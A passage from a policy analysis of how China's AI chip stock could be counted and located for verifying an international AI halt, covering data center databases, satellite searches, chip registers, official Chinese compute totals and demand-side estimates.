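Other lists include more Chinese sites but give less information about chips. Baxtel's *China Data Center Market*, a commercial directory, lists 12 operating sites for Huawei Cloud with 448 megawatts and 21 for China Telecom with 482. It covers data centers of every kind, so these figures don't show how much of the power goes to AI chips. Official categories are more useful because they count AI centers separately. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 large and very large data centers, 60 "intelligent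 computing centers" and 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023. A list of the 60 AI centers would be manageable for a halt if it included addresses and chip counts, but it would omit any AI servers that companies keep in the 633 other data centers.

Private databases may be better. Pilz and colleagues note that SemiAnalysis and The Information sell access to theirs, but that such databases usually don't disclose their methods or sources. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much these databases miss.

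Investment is another possible proxy for missing chip counts. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 announced data centers outside the United States and weights them by cost, on the rough assumption that compute is proportional to cost. Many entries lack precise financial or technical information. The assumption is also weak for China, where the same money buys far more compute from some chip makers than from others.

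### Why the older Chinese entries have no names

Pilz and colleagues did not rely only on automated searches to find Chinese clusters. Two analysts who read Chinese ran separate searches for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the team drew on published compilations of Chinese machines. They withheld the method, the compilations and the names from the paper because, after earlier public reports cited Chinese websites, some of those pages disappeared or began to serve malware.

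The public version of the database therefore omits the names and links of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit. A cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000 and one of 16,000 as 20,000, so two nearly equal clusters can seem to differ by a factor of two. The rounding errors should partly cancel out over many entries, so the data are tolerable for estimating national totals. The public version is useless for a halt, and anyone planning one would need to request the private version.

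Epoch AI says the older database is "broadly representative" despite its low coverage. That is hard to check for China, because few Chinese owners still report to the TOP500 and, as Pilz and colleagues point out, companies everywhere are vague about their largest systems. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance in their dataset. If Chinese companies disclosed less of their computing capacity than American companies did, the true American share was lower.

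By 2026 Epoch AI was publishing named Chinese sites with their owners, satellite images and dates. The shift from web pages to satellite images probably made this easier, because a web page about a cluster can disappear soon after someone cites it, but nobody in China can delete an image from a foreign satellite company's archive. The opening date for Horinger's next building still depends on a local government notice, which could also disappear.

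### Planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation that used planning documents to find Chinese AI sites. Its reporters collected investment approvals, tenders and company filings from Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, and compared them with satellite images and what they saw on visits. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, local governments approved 39 data centers in the last quarter of 2024, which were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips.

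The chips were H100s and H200s, which Nvidia couldn't legally sell to China at the time. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of them, or 70 percent of the planned capacity, were meant for one site. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* describes the site as a state-backed compound and names the energy company Nyocor as the only firm that Bloomberg identified.

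Bloomberg confirmed that there was a construction site outside Yiwu County, in the Gobi Desert, but not that anyone had the chips. The word "secures" in Asia Business Daily's headline therefore goes too far. According to The Decoder, the project documents don't describe how the companies meant to get the chips. A developer has reasons to list the best chips in an application whether or not it can buy them, if only to impress the officials who approve it.

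The planned 115,000 chips are also hard to reconcile with estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024 is 169,000, so these projects would have needed two-thirds of that year's smuggled supply. The plan looks more plausible over a longer period, since 115,000 is a quarter of the median through 2025. RCR Wireless News reports that American officials doubted China could obtain so many. The Decoder quotes one of them, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department, as treating smuggling itself as an established fact, which is consistent with doubting the quantity.

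Later satellite images could show whether the buildings opened, but not whether they contained the chips originally planned. At 1,470 watts each, 115,000 H100s would need 169 megawatts of IT power. If the developers used the same power capacity for Huawei's chips, at Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, they would have about 80,000 H100 equivalents, and the buildings might look much the same from above.

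Approvals cover small projects better than satellite images do. The 34,500 chips outside the main compound would average about 900 per project if the compound counts as one of the 39 projects, and somewhat more if it counts as several. Nine hundred chips need only 1.3 megawatts. A building that small would not stand out in satellite images, but an approval gives at least its county.

### Counting cloud regions

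Cloud companies publish some location data because customers want to know where their programs will run. They divide their data centers into regions, each usually named after a city, state or country, and list the types of chip that customers can rent in each. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, at the University of Oxford, used these lists to work out which countries have AI chips that the public can rent, and which countries' companies control those chips. The OECD has published a similar count.

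Counting cloud regions is a good way to find countries with no AI cloud, but it can't measure how much compute the others have. A region with 500 H100s and one with 100,000 both count as one region that offers H100s. A region also has no exact address, since it may consist of several buildings around a city.

The method leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use. If ByteDance uses all the chips in a building for its own products, customers can't rent them and they don't appear on any price list. The method also misses university clusters and government systems, and a company with smuggled chips has a reason not to advertise them. These omissions are too large for the method to give a national total for China, where ByteDance alone may account for the largest site in the table above.

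### How many buildings there are to search

The alternative to waiting for reports is to examine every data center that might contain AI chips. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated how many there are of each size, using figures from big technology companies and the world's data center electricity use as a check:

| Power capacity | Estimated number worldwide | 70% interval |
|---|---|---|
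| Over 100 MW | 140 | 110–225 |
| 10–100 MW | 400 | 225–1,100 |
| Over 0.1 MW | | 10,000–30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten add the first two intervals to get 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Adding the ends of intervals normally makes the range too wide, but it may be fair here because Pilz and Heim derived the second estimate from the first, so an error in the first would carry over to the second. Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many company-owned data centers and many in China. Their figures date from 2023, before most of the AI building boom, so the numbers today are surely higher.

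Inspectors with a government's cooperation could visit roughly a thousand sites. Visiting thirty thousand would be much harder, and most of those buildings have no AI chips. The 10-megawatt threshold also corresponds to less compute in China than elsewhere. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, 10 megawatts of IT power supports only about 4,800 H100e, or about 6,200 Ascend 910Cs.

Software can help narrow the search for larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, where the classifier's useful limit may lie.

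American building statistics suggest that cooling equipment makes data centers with more chips easier to spot. A facility for 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres and needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A facility for 1,000 H100e can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container.

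Ownership records also help bound the number of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group. They think further work could trace all but about a million chips, which they take as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The real limit must be much lower, because people would notice a million H100s in one place. They would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2, the world's largest known AI data center.

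### Registers of individual chips

Governments could track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations. In their own version, officials would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. They consider this feasible because TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips and three firms make nearly all the memory. That argument is much weaker for Huawei's supply chain, which China is moving to its own factories. Foreign officials could not follow a chip from SMIC unless China let them.

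A register needs to identify each chip, and serial numbers already do this, as Gigabyte showed when it traced the Shanghai rack. But a serial number only helps once someone has read it off the machine. Until then, the register still lists the last address an owner reported.

Vendors can send inspectors, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed, but an inspection goes out of date as soon as someone moves a server. For inspections to be convincing, inspectors would have to match serial numbers against sales records, not just count servers, and return without warning.

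Location-checking software could repeat the check every day. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a one-millisecond round trip can't be more than 100 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. If a chip registered in Johor were really in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds, compared with about one from Johor.

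This is good enough for export controls, which depend mainly on which country a chip is in. It is less helpful for a halt, because a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres covers over 31,000 square kilometres and may contain dozens of data centers. The internet provider might be able to say which building the replies came from. A chip disconnected from the internet sends no reply, and nobody can tell from the missing reply whether the chip is in a warehouse, broken, or running in a closed network.

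In December 2025 Nvidia described monitoring software that customers could choose to install. Honest customers are the most likely to install it. The US Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips, starting within six months of becoming law. It would also require exporters to report chips they learn have been diverted.

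Neither would cover much of China's present stock of AI chips. Chinese companies made half of it, and an American law can't require tracking software on a Huawei chip. Nvidia or a server maker has the serial numbers of the smuggled chips on record, but probably listed under the wrong buyer, and the people using these chips have a strong reason to stop them from reporting their location. The rest arrived lawfully before any such rule, so Nvidia would need their owners' consent to add the software.

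An American register would be more useful for the H200s that the United States may still license. The Commerce Department could require serial numbers, installation addresses and regular checks before each shipment. ChinaTalk also wants American officials to adopt a Know Your Customer scheme that would require sellers to establish who is using their compute. That could help with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the cloud provider has a customer's name and a contract even if no official has seen the data center.

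## Checking the count against official totals and workloads

The Chinese government collects reports from part of the industry, and every few months it announces a national total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI compute. The announcements don't list machines, owners or addresses, but analysts can check the supply-side count against the totals, which come from people with better access than foreign analysts have.

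Two bodies make these announcements: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Data Administration (NDA).

| Date | Body | Total (EFLOPS) | Number format | H100e, if dense FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | NDA | 90 | FP32 | |
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | Not stated | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | NDA | 1,590 | FP16 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | Not stated | 1.90 million |
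| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | Not stated | 2.21 million |
| July 2026 | NDA | 2,450 | FP16 | 2.47 million |
| September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | Not stated | 2.62 million |

The ministry's figures come from its officials' public statements. A deputy minister gave the figure of 788 at a conference in August 2025, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). The next two figures are in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and 央视新闻's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). The latest is from a press conference that 周 and 赵 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

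The NDA gives its totals in petaflops, or thousandths of an exaflops. For its last two totals, the Xinhua reports *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) and *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) give the number format as FP16.

The ministry probably uses FP16 too. Linear interpolation between its June and September 2026 figures gives about 2,320 EFLOPS for the end of July, 5 percent below the NDA's total. If it used FP32 or FP8, its figure would differ from the NDA's by a factor of two or more. If local officials follow the same convention, the 146,000 petaflops they claim for the Horinger New Area are also FP16, and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus there fits within that figure.

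### Why 90 became 788

The table shows China's AI compute rising almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, from 90 to 788 EFLOPS. Most of that rise must come from a change in counting, though *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (People's Daily, 2025) presented it as real growth.

The 90 EFLOPS were 32 percent of a national total of 280 for all kinds of computing, according to 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, a government survey. The NDA's annual report, 国家数据局's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gives those 280 EFLOPS in FP32. AI chips are much slower in FP32 than in FP16. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 19.5 trillion in FP32, or 156 trillion in TF32, Nvidia's shortened version of FP32. Converting a total from FP32 to FP16 could therefore multiply it by anything from 2 to 16.

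The new series may also cover more chips. The survey's chart describes its figures as the capacity of computing centers, which could leave out servers that companies keep elsewhere. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a think tank under MIIT, has counted both ways. Its blue book, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), puts all Chinese computing in 2023 at 230 EFLOPS by counting facilities and at 435 by counting six years of equipment shipments. By the survey's figures, AI made up 30 percent of the computing centers' total that year. It made up two-thirds of the shipments total. That gives 69 EFLOPS of AI compute by the facility count and about 290 by the shipment count.

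China's plans also point to a break in the series. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reported a target of 300 EFLOPS for all computing by the end of 2025, with AI providing 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS. On the old scale, 788 would have been more than seven times the AI target six months before the deadline.

Private figures suggest that little of the jump was growth. 谷 reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, eight times the official figure for that year. If they were right, the June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS was only 9 percent higher. Their estimate must be in FP16 or a similar format, because it implies that China added 309 EFLOPS in 2024, which would have taken 16 million A100s in FP32.

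The announcements don't explain the break, so we can't tell how much of it came from the format and how much from wider coverage. The series seems consistent from June 2025 on, since the ministry's growth rate of 177 percent for the year to June 2026 matches the rise from 788 to 2,185.

### The official total and the supply-side count

An H100 does about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second in FP16, half its FP8 speed. Dividing the official 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 by the FP16 speed gives 1.6 million H100s. This figure is comparable with a count in H100e as long as other chips also run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as most in the Chinese stock do.

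The official total is about 12 percent below ChinaTalk's in-country total of 1.8 million H100e. But it is unclear from the announcements whether the chip speeds include sparsity, which doubles a chip's advertised speed. If they all do, the official total is 0.8 million H100e, which is below even the widest range for ChinaTalk's count. If only the speeds for Nvidia's chips do, the total is about 1.1 million, assuming ChinaTalk's mix of chips.

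Smuggled chips add uncertainty because their owners have some reason not to declare them. If officials counted none, the official figure should be compared with ChinaTalk's total without smuggling, about 1.36 million. It would then be 18 percent too high instead of 12 percent too low. Either way, the dense reading fits the supply-side count reasonably well, but not closely enough to determine how many chips were smuggled.

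The fit is also weaker evidence if officials use the same kind of data as ChinaTalk. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) describes how the think tank calculated an earlier total:

*AI compute = sum over the last six years of (AI chips shipped in the year × average speed of those chips)*

It converted the result to FP32 and used no list of machines. This is a supply-side count with cruder inputs, because it applies one average speed to everything from small inference cards to the best training chips. For 2020, the method gave China 52 percent of the world's AI compute and the United States 19 percent, which is hard to believe. If today's official totals rest on a similar calculation, they could contain the same errors about shipments as ChinaTalk's figures.

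A forecast by IDC and Inspur offers a partial check on the official totals, although Inspur sells AI servers and benefits from talk of rising demand. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives their forecast for 2026 as 2,576.5 EFLOPS. The growth rate in the title implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, and the official total for that year is 16 percent higher. By September 2026, the ministry's figure had passed their forecast for the whole year.

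The increases are harder to reconcile than the totals. Between June and December 2025, the official figure rose by 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimates for Huawei's output and smuggling in all of 2025 add up to about a million H100e. China could have installed most of a year's supply in six months if many chips had been in storage until buildings were ready, but better reporting probably also contributed to the rise.

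The official total rose by 1.4 million H100e in the year to June 2026. Electricity statistics, which are independent of chip shipments, allow for between 1.0 and 1.9 million new H100e running at full power over nearly the same period. The official increase is within that range but above the low end, which assumes Huawei's less efficient chips. The additions must therefore include a good number of Nvidia chips, or chips that don't run at full power.

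### Is China's compute 6,000 times what the TOP500 shows?

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with the Chinese machines on the TOP500. Its article, which The Star carried as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, attributes the idea of a "dark pool" of compute to unnamed experts. The division is correct, and the ratio of 6,000 implies that the Chinese machines on the list totalled about 0.31 EFLOPS. But the ministry's figure is almost certainly in FP16, while the TOP500's are in FP64.

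The article acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. It estimates that the 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to between 120 and 230 on the TOP500's standard, which reduces the ratio to between 380 and 730. Even this lower ratio is probably too high, because the conversion assumes that AI chips run 8 to 16 times slower in FP64 than in FP16, and some slow down far more. Nvidia's H20, for example, does about 148 trillion operations per second in FP16 but only about 1 trillion in FP64.

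Two months later, LineShine, a Chinese machine with no AI accelerators, entered the list with 2.198 EFLOPS. That single submission cut the unadjusted ratio by a factor of eight, to below 1,000, so the ratio is a poor measure of hidden AI compute.

The same arithmetic would also make American compute look undisclosed. The five largest American sites in Epoch AI's database have 4.9 million H100 equivalents, or about 4,850 EFLOPS in FP16. That is 2,700 times the Linpack score of El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the TOP500. But satellite images of all five sites are public.

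The most misleading part of the headline is the phrase "current estimates". The TOP500 doesn't estimate national AI compute. ChinaTalk's estimate of the in-country total at the end of 2025 is about 1,800 EFLOPS when converted to FP16, and the ministry's figure for March 2026 was only 5 percent higher.

### What Beijing can monitor

The government's monitoring covers only part of this compute. At the end of July 2026, 1.45 million of the 2.45 million petaflops were within the monitoring scope of a national platform, according to 高 and 向. A month earlier, *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台* (王, 2026) reported that 1.4 of 2.4 million petaflops were connected to the NDA's trial platform for a national computing network. Both reports put the share at just under 60 percent. The figure for the other million petaflops, about a million H100e, must come from another source, such as shipment data or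 periodic reports by owners, so the national total is not accurate to the three or four digits given.

A platform can also monitor data centers without controlling them. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the platform monitored 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025 but could schedule work on only 110,000 petaflops, or 7 percent of the national total.

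MIIT runs a separate system, the China Computing Power Platform. In September 2026 it announced unified monitoring of the whole country's compute, with all 31 mainland provincial-level regions taking part, up from ten a year earlier. But *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (邵, 2026) lists unclear inventories and slow monitoring among the problems the platform is meant to solve. A province can connect its own platform to the national one before all of its data centers have connected to the provincial platform.

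For a halt with Chinese cooperation, even the partial list would be far better than anything outsiders have. The monitored capacity is about 1.5 million H100e, six times the total at the three Chinese sites for which Epoch AI has published estimates. If the number of monitored facilities hadn't grown since December, they would average about 1,300 H100e each. At Horinger's ratio, a facility of that size needs 2.7 megawatts, far too little to find by satellite. Some sites are much larger than the average. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports that China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September.

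Without cooperation, analysts can use the announcements to locate the compute only by region. The NDA says that over 85 percent of it is in eight national hubs and three zones where officials plan power and computing together. Knowing this barely narrows a search, because the hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

### Counting work instead of chips

Analysts can also start from the other end and estimate how many chips China's AI services and developers need. ChinaTalk published a demand-side estimate of this kind a day after its supply-side count. It has two stages:

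*minimum installed chips = busy inference chips ÷ 55% + training chips*

*whole fleet = minimum installed chips ÷ 20%*

ChinaTalk estimates that inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. It assumes that only 55 percent of the chips in service are working at any moment, because demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. That implies 431,000 H100e in service for inference. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Assuming that these are only 20 percent of all chips, because others are in transit, in reserve or not yet fully online, gives a total of 2.8 million H100e.

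ChinaTalk bases its largest inference item, companies' use of models through programming interfaces (APIs), on American usage. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each used over a trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 each used over 10 billion. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Counting each organisation at the minimum for its group gives 290 trillion tokens. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, so this usage needs about 41,000 H100e. It then adds other American suppliers by judgement and puts Chinese demand at 40 percent of the American total, which comes to 50,000 H100e.

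Other items have even less support. ChinaTalk allots 30,000 H100e to the algorithms that recommend videos and products, and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure it is least confident in. It estimates that about 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. They would need nearly 16,000 at the compute per token it assumes for business customers, so ChinaTalk must assume that casual requests run on models that need much less compute.

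ChinaTalk bases its training estimate on DeepSeek's disclosure that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. It raises this figure by half for suspected underreporting, then estimates how many runs and experiments five large developers, ten smaller ones and five state or military groups carry out in a year. Video models, simulations for self-driving cars and other research bring the total to 298 million H100e-hours. A cluster that trains for four months a year at 80 percent use provides 2,336 hours per chip, so the total requires the 128,000 H100e. If the clusters trained all year, about 43,000 H100e would be enough.

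Official token counts suggest that at least one input is far off. In July 2026 a spokesperson for the National Bureau of Statistics said that China's daily token use had reached several hundred trillion, according to Global Times. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, even 200 trillion a day would require over 10 million H100e, several times any estimate of the national stock. Most of those tokens must therefore require much less computing than that rate implies. Models process input text faster than they generate output, for instance, and can reuse earlier computation when text repeats. Analysts can't convert a token count into a chip count to within a factor of ten until they know the mix of models and requests.

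### Does the match with the supply side mean anything?

The demand-side estimate of 2.8 million H100e is almost identical to the headline figure from ChinaTalk's supply-side count. The two authors didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so neither adjusted their estimate to fit the other's. The match is still very weak evidence for either figure.

One reason is that the 20 percent figure is uncertain. ChinaTalk based it on conversations and on the range that others have proposed, and considers 10 to 30 percent plausible. The fleet estimate is 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. If the 55 percent for inference also varies over ChinaTalk's range of 40 to 70 percent, the fleet could be from 1.6 to 7.2 million, a range that would include nearly every serious estimate of Chinese compute.

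The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of the whole fleet that is busy at a given moment, so the number divided by 20 percent should include only busy chips. But the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are waiting for requests and training chips that are idle for eight months of the year. Averaged over the year, training keeps about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000, and dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half the published result. For the total to be 2.8 million, fewer than 10 percent of the chips would have to be busy.

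The supply-side estimate also includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. They belong in a comparison with demand because a Chinese chatbot can run on servers in Malaysia, but including them means the match can't confirm the 1.8 million inside China. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the rented chips alone could do all the work in the demand-side estimate at about 26 percent use. Companies are also unlikely to leave rented chips idle as often as the 20 percent figure implies, since they pay for them by the hour or month.

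The method would still fail as a check if analysts compared the corrected 1.4 million with the in-country 1.8 million. The two figures would agree if 15 percent of the fleet were busy, which is at least as plausible as 20 percent. Analysts can use the demand estimate only to work out how idle the chips would have to be if the supply-side count were right.

In ChinaTalk's scenarios for the end of 2026, China's fleet would grow to 5 million H100e if inference demand doubled during the year and the share of busy chips stayed the same. It would reach 11 million if demand grew fivefold, roughly the rate at which ChinaTalk says token use has been growing worldwide. The official total for September was 2.6 million. China may have met much of the extra demand by using its existing chips more or by running more efficient models, neither of which adds to the fleet.

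### How idle are the data centers?

Published figures for idle capacity often measure different things. Suppose a data center has filled 76 percent of its racks, customers have rented 70 percent of the chips in them, and those chips are busy half the time. Its owner could truthfully report 76 percent occupancy, even though only about 27 percent of the chips it was built to hold are working at any given time, on average. Epoch AI's 76 percent for the Horinger area is therefore compatible with Tencent's estimate of below 30 percent use nationwide.

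The state research institute CAICT acknowledges the problem but does not quantify it. Its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) says that use varies widely between AI data centers and singles out those built by local governments and state investment platforms. Such owners may build to attract industry before they have customers. Their centers can also be too small to train a large foundation model, which CAICT says takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips. It says centers in the range of 100 petaflops (about 100 H100e) are enough for tuning small models and for inference.

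At the other extreme, 邵 quotes the director of a center run with the Weiqiao industrial group, who says close to 100 percent of its capacity is in use. The center serves the group's factories and materials research, so it had customers from the start. One manager's figure can't represent the country, but it shows why a single national utilization rate is a poor guide to any one center.

Official rack counts suggest that much of the newest capacity is not yet being used. Standard racks in service rose from 10.85 million in June 2025 to 15.56 million a year later. At the ministry's convention of 2.5 kilowatts per rack, the increase equals 11.8 gigawatts. The average load in the official electricity category for data services rose by only about 3.8 gigawatts over nearly the same period. Data centers outside that category account for some of the gap, and operators seldom run racks at their full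 rating. The rest could be empty racks or idle chips, which the official counts don't separate.

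## How much compute a halt could fail to locate

Officials who order a halt need addresses, the names of operators, and good reason to believe that no large group of chips is missing from their list. Open sources give addresses and likely operators for a few large Chinese sites, but finding more sites does not prove that none remain.

### The accounting test

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium and plutonium, and much of their answer is bookkeeping. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as keeping and checking careful records of who makes nuclear material, where it goes, and how people use and dispose of it. For chips, a country would declare its stock, and outsiders would estimate the same stock from evidence that the country doesn't control:

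*unaccounted compute = independently estimated stock − declared stock*

The result is a reason for suspicion only if it is larger than the likely error in the estimate.

Inspectors could check the declared stock quite precisely, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas nuclear plants handle powders, liquids and gases that staff have to weigh and sample. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report their data centers and count the chips in them, and that inspectors then look for a random sample of those chips. Cameras would record any removals between visits. But a sample drawn from the declaration can't reveal a chip that the declaration omits. Sastry and colleagues point out that border officials also find chips harder to detect than nuclear material, because chips aren't radioactive.

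The independent estimate is much less precise. ChinaTalk's in-country total for the end of 2025 is 1.8 million H100e, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million if the errors in its components are independent. If China declared 1.7 million, the gap would be 100,000 H100e, or 6 percent of the estimate, and nobody could distinguish it from error. If the true stock were 1.8 million, China would have to omit more than 400,000 before its declaration fell below the range. Even a declaration that matched the estimate exactly would omit 900,000 H100e if the true stock were 2.7 million.

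Smuggled chips alone account for most of this uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval for them spans about 1.3 million H100e, roughly 16 times the compute operating at Huawei's Horinger campus. To detect a gap of 100,000 H100e, analysts would need to know the whole national stock to within about 5 percent.

China's official totals allow a rough trial of the test, although they are statistics and not a treaty declaration. The total for the end of 2025 is below ChinaTalk's count if officials included smuggled chips, and above it if they didn't. Because the direction of the gap depends on how officials counted, the gap can't show whether China has hidden data centers.

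The test would work better for chips that factories haven't made yet. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) describes two ways to verify that few advanced chips are at undeclared locations. Inspectors can search those locations, or show that chips couldn't have reached them without monitoring detecting their secret production or removal. The second approach means watching what chip factories buy, inspecting the factories for undeclared machines, and following finished chips in transit.

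The later such tracking starts, the larger the stock that inspectors would have to search for. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's 2026 production is 880,000 H100e, so 100,000 H100e would be about six weeks of output.

### What 100,000 H100e could train

A cluster's total output during a training run is:

*operations = number of H100e × FP16 peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds*

An H100's peak FP16 performance is about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second. At 35 percent of that rate, 100,000 H100e would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 180 days. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in its published estimates as of September 2025. A gap in the accounts that looks like ordinary error could therefore include enough compute for a training run of that size.

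The comparison is a year old, and developers have probably trained larger models since, so a hidden project of this size might not reach the frontier. Huawei's chips might also achieve less than 35 percent of their peak throughput. At 20 percent, the cluster would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 180 days.

Better training methods work in the other direction. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, about 11,000 H100e could do what takes 100,000 today. This is one reason why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting AI research as well as chips. The report, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, contains a full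 draft treaty. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

A halt that also covered running existing models would be even harder to enforce. Scher and Thiergart note that people can already run small models on a personal laptop.

### A gap in the accounts isn't a cluster

If 100,000 H100e were missing from a declaration, they would probably not all be in one place. Part of any gap comes from chips that analysts counted twice or that have since failed, and universities and small companies would own others. One seller of smuggled chips described typical orders of 200 or 300. At Epoch AI's average of 1.42 H100e per smuggled chip, an order of 300 is about 430 H100e, so 100,000 H100e would be spread over more than 200 such buyers. Someone would have to buy or seize the chips and connect them before using them together to train a large model.

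A single site that large would be conspicuous. It would need about 130 megawatts of IT power with H100s, or 210 with Huawei's chips at Horinger's ratio. Horinger, at 170 megawatts, is plainly visible from orbit. Scher and colleagues consider sites above 100,000 H100e hard to hide because of their size, power draw and the public reporting about them. They think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100e.

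Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They agree that 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but they don't think searchers could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner were trying to hide them. They also acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 for unconcealed sites comes from a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A determined government could also split a training run between sites, as Google has already done with Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. A government could easily afford this even if it raised the cost of the run by 30 percent. Each site would need only 6.5 megawatts of IT power, which is below the size at which satellite searches have worked reliably.

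But 20 sites need 20 sets of staff, and a fast network to link them. If each site had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, searchers would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one wouldn't necessarily lead them to the other 19, but it would show that the declaration was false.

### What governments could add

Governments have sources that independent analysts lack. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods and sort them by the access they require:

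- Without the other country's permission: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence
- With its permission: inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers
- With agreed changes to hardware: chips that report their location, and chips that report forbidden uses

Outside analysts already use satellite images, electricity statistics and customs data. A government could get sharper images, customs entries that data firms don't sell, and grid data that spies have collected. It could also require banks to report large purchases of AI hardware, and then check those reports against customs records. That would help most in countries whose banks cooperate, such as those that smugglers move hardware through on the way to China.

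Whistleblowers are the most promising addition because an insider can supply an address. The usual precedent for paying them comes from finance, where three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million, a fifth of the company's $415 million settlement. An engineer at a secret Chinese data center would run far greater risks, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect.

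In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking what declared chips are doing from showing that there are no undeclared ones. They propose six layers of verification. Three use features built into chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Finding existing chips at an unknown location would depend mostly on the three human layers, since nobody can attach a device to a chip they haven't found. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

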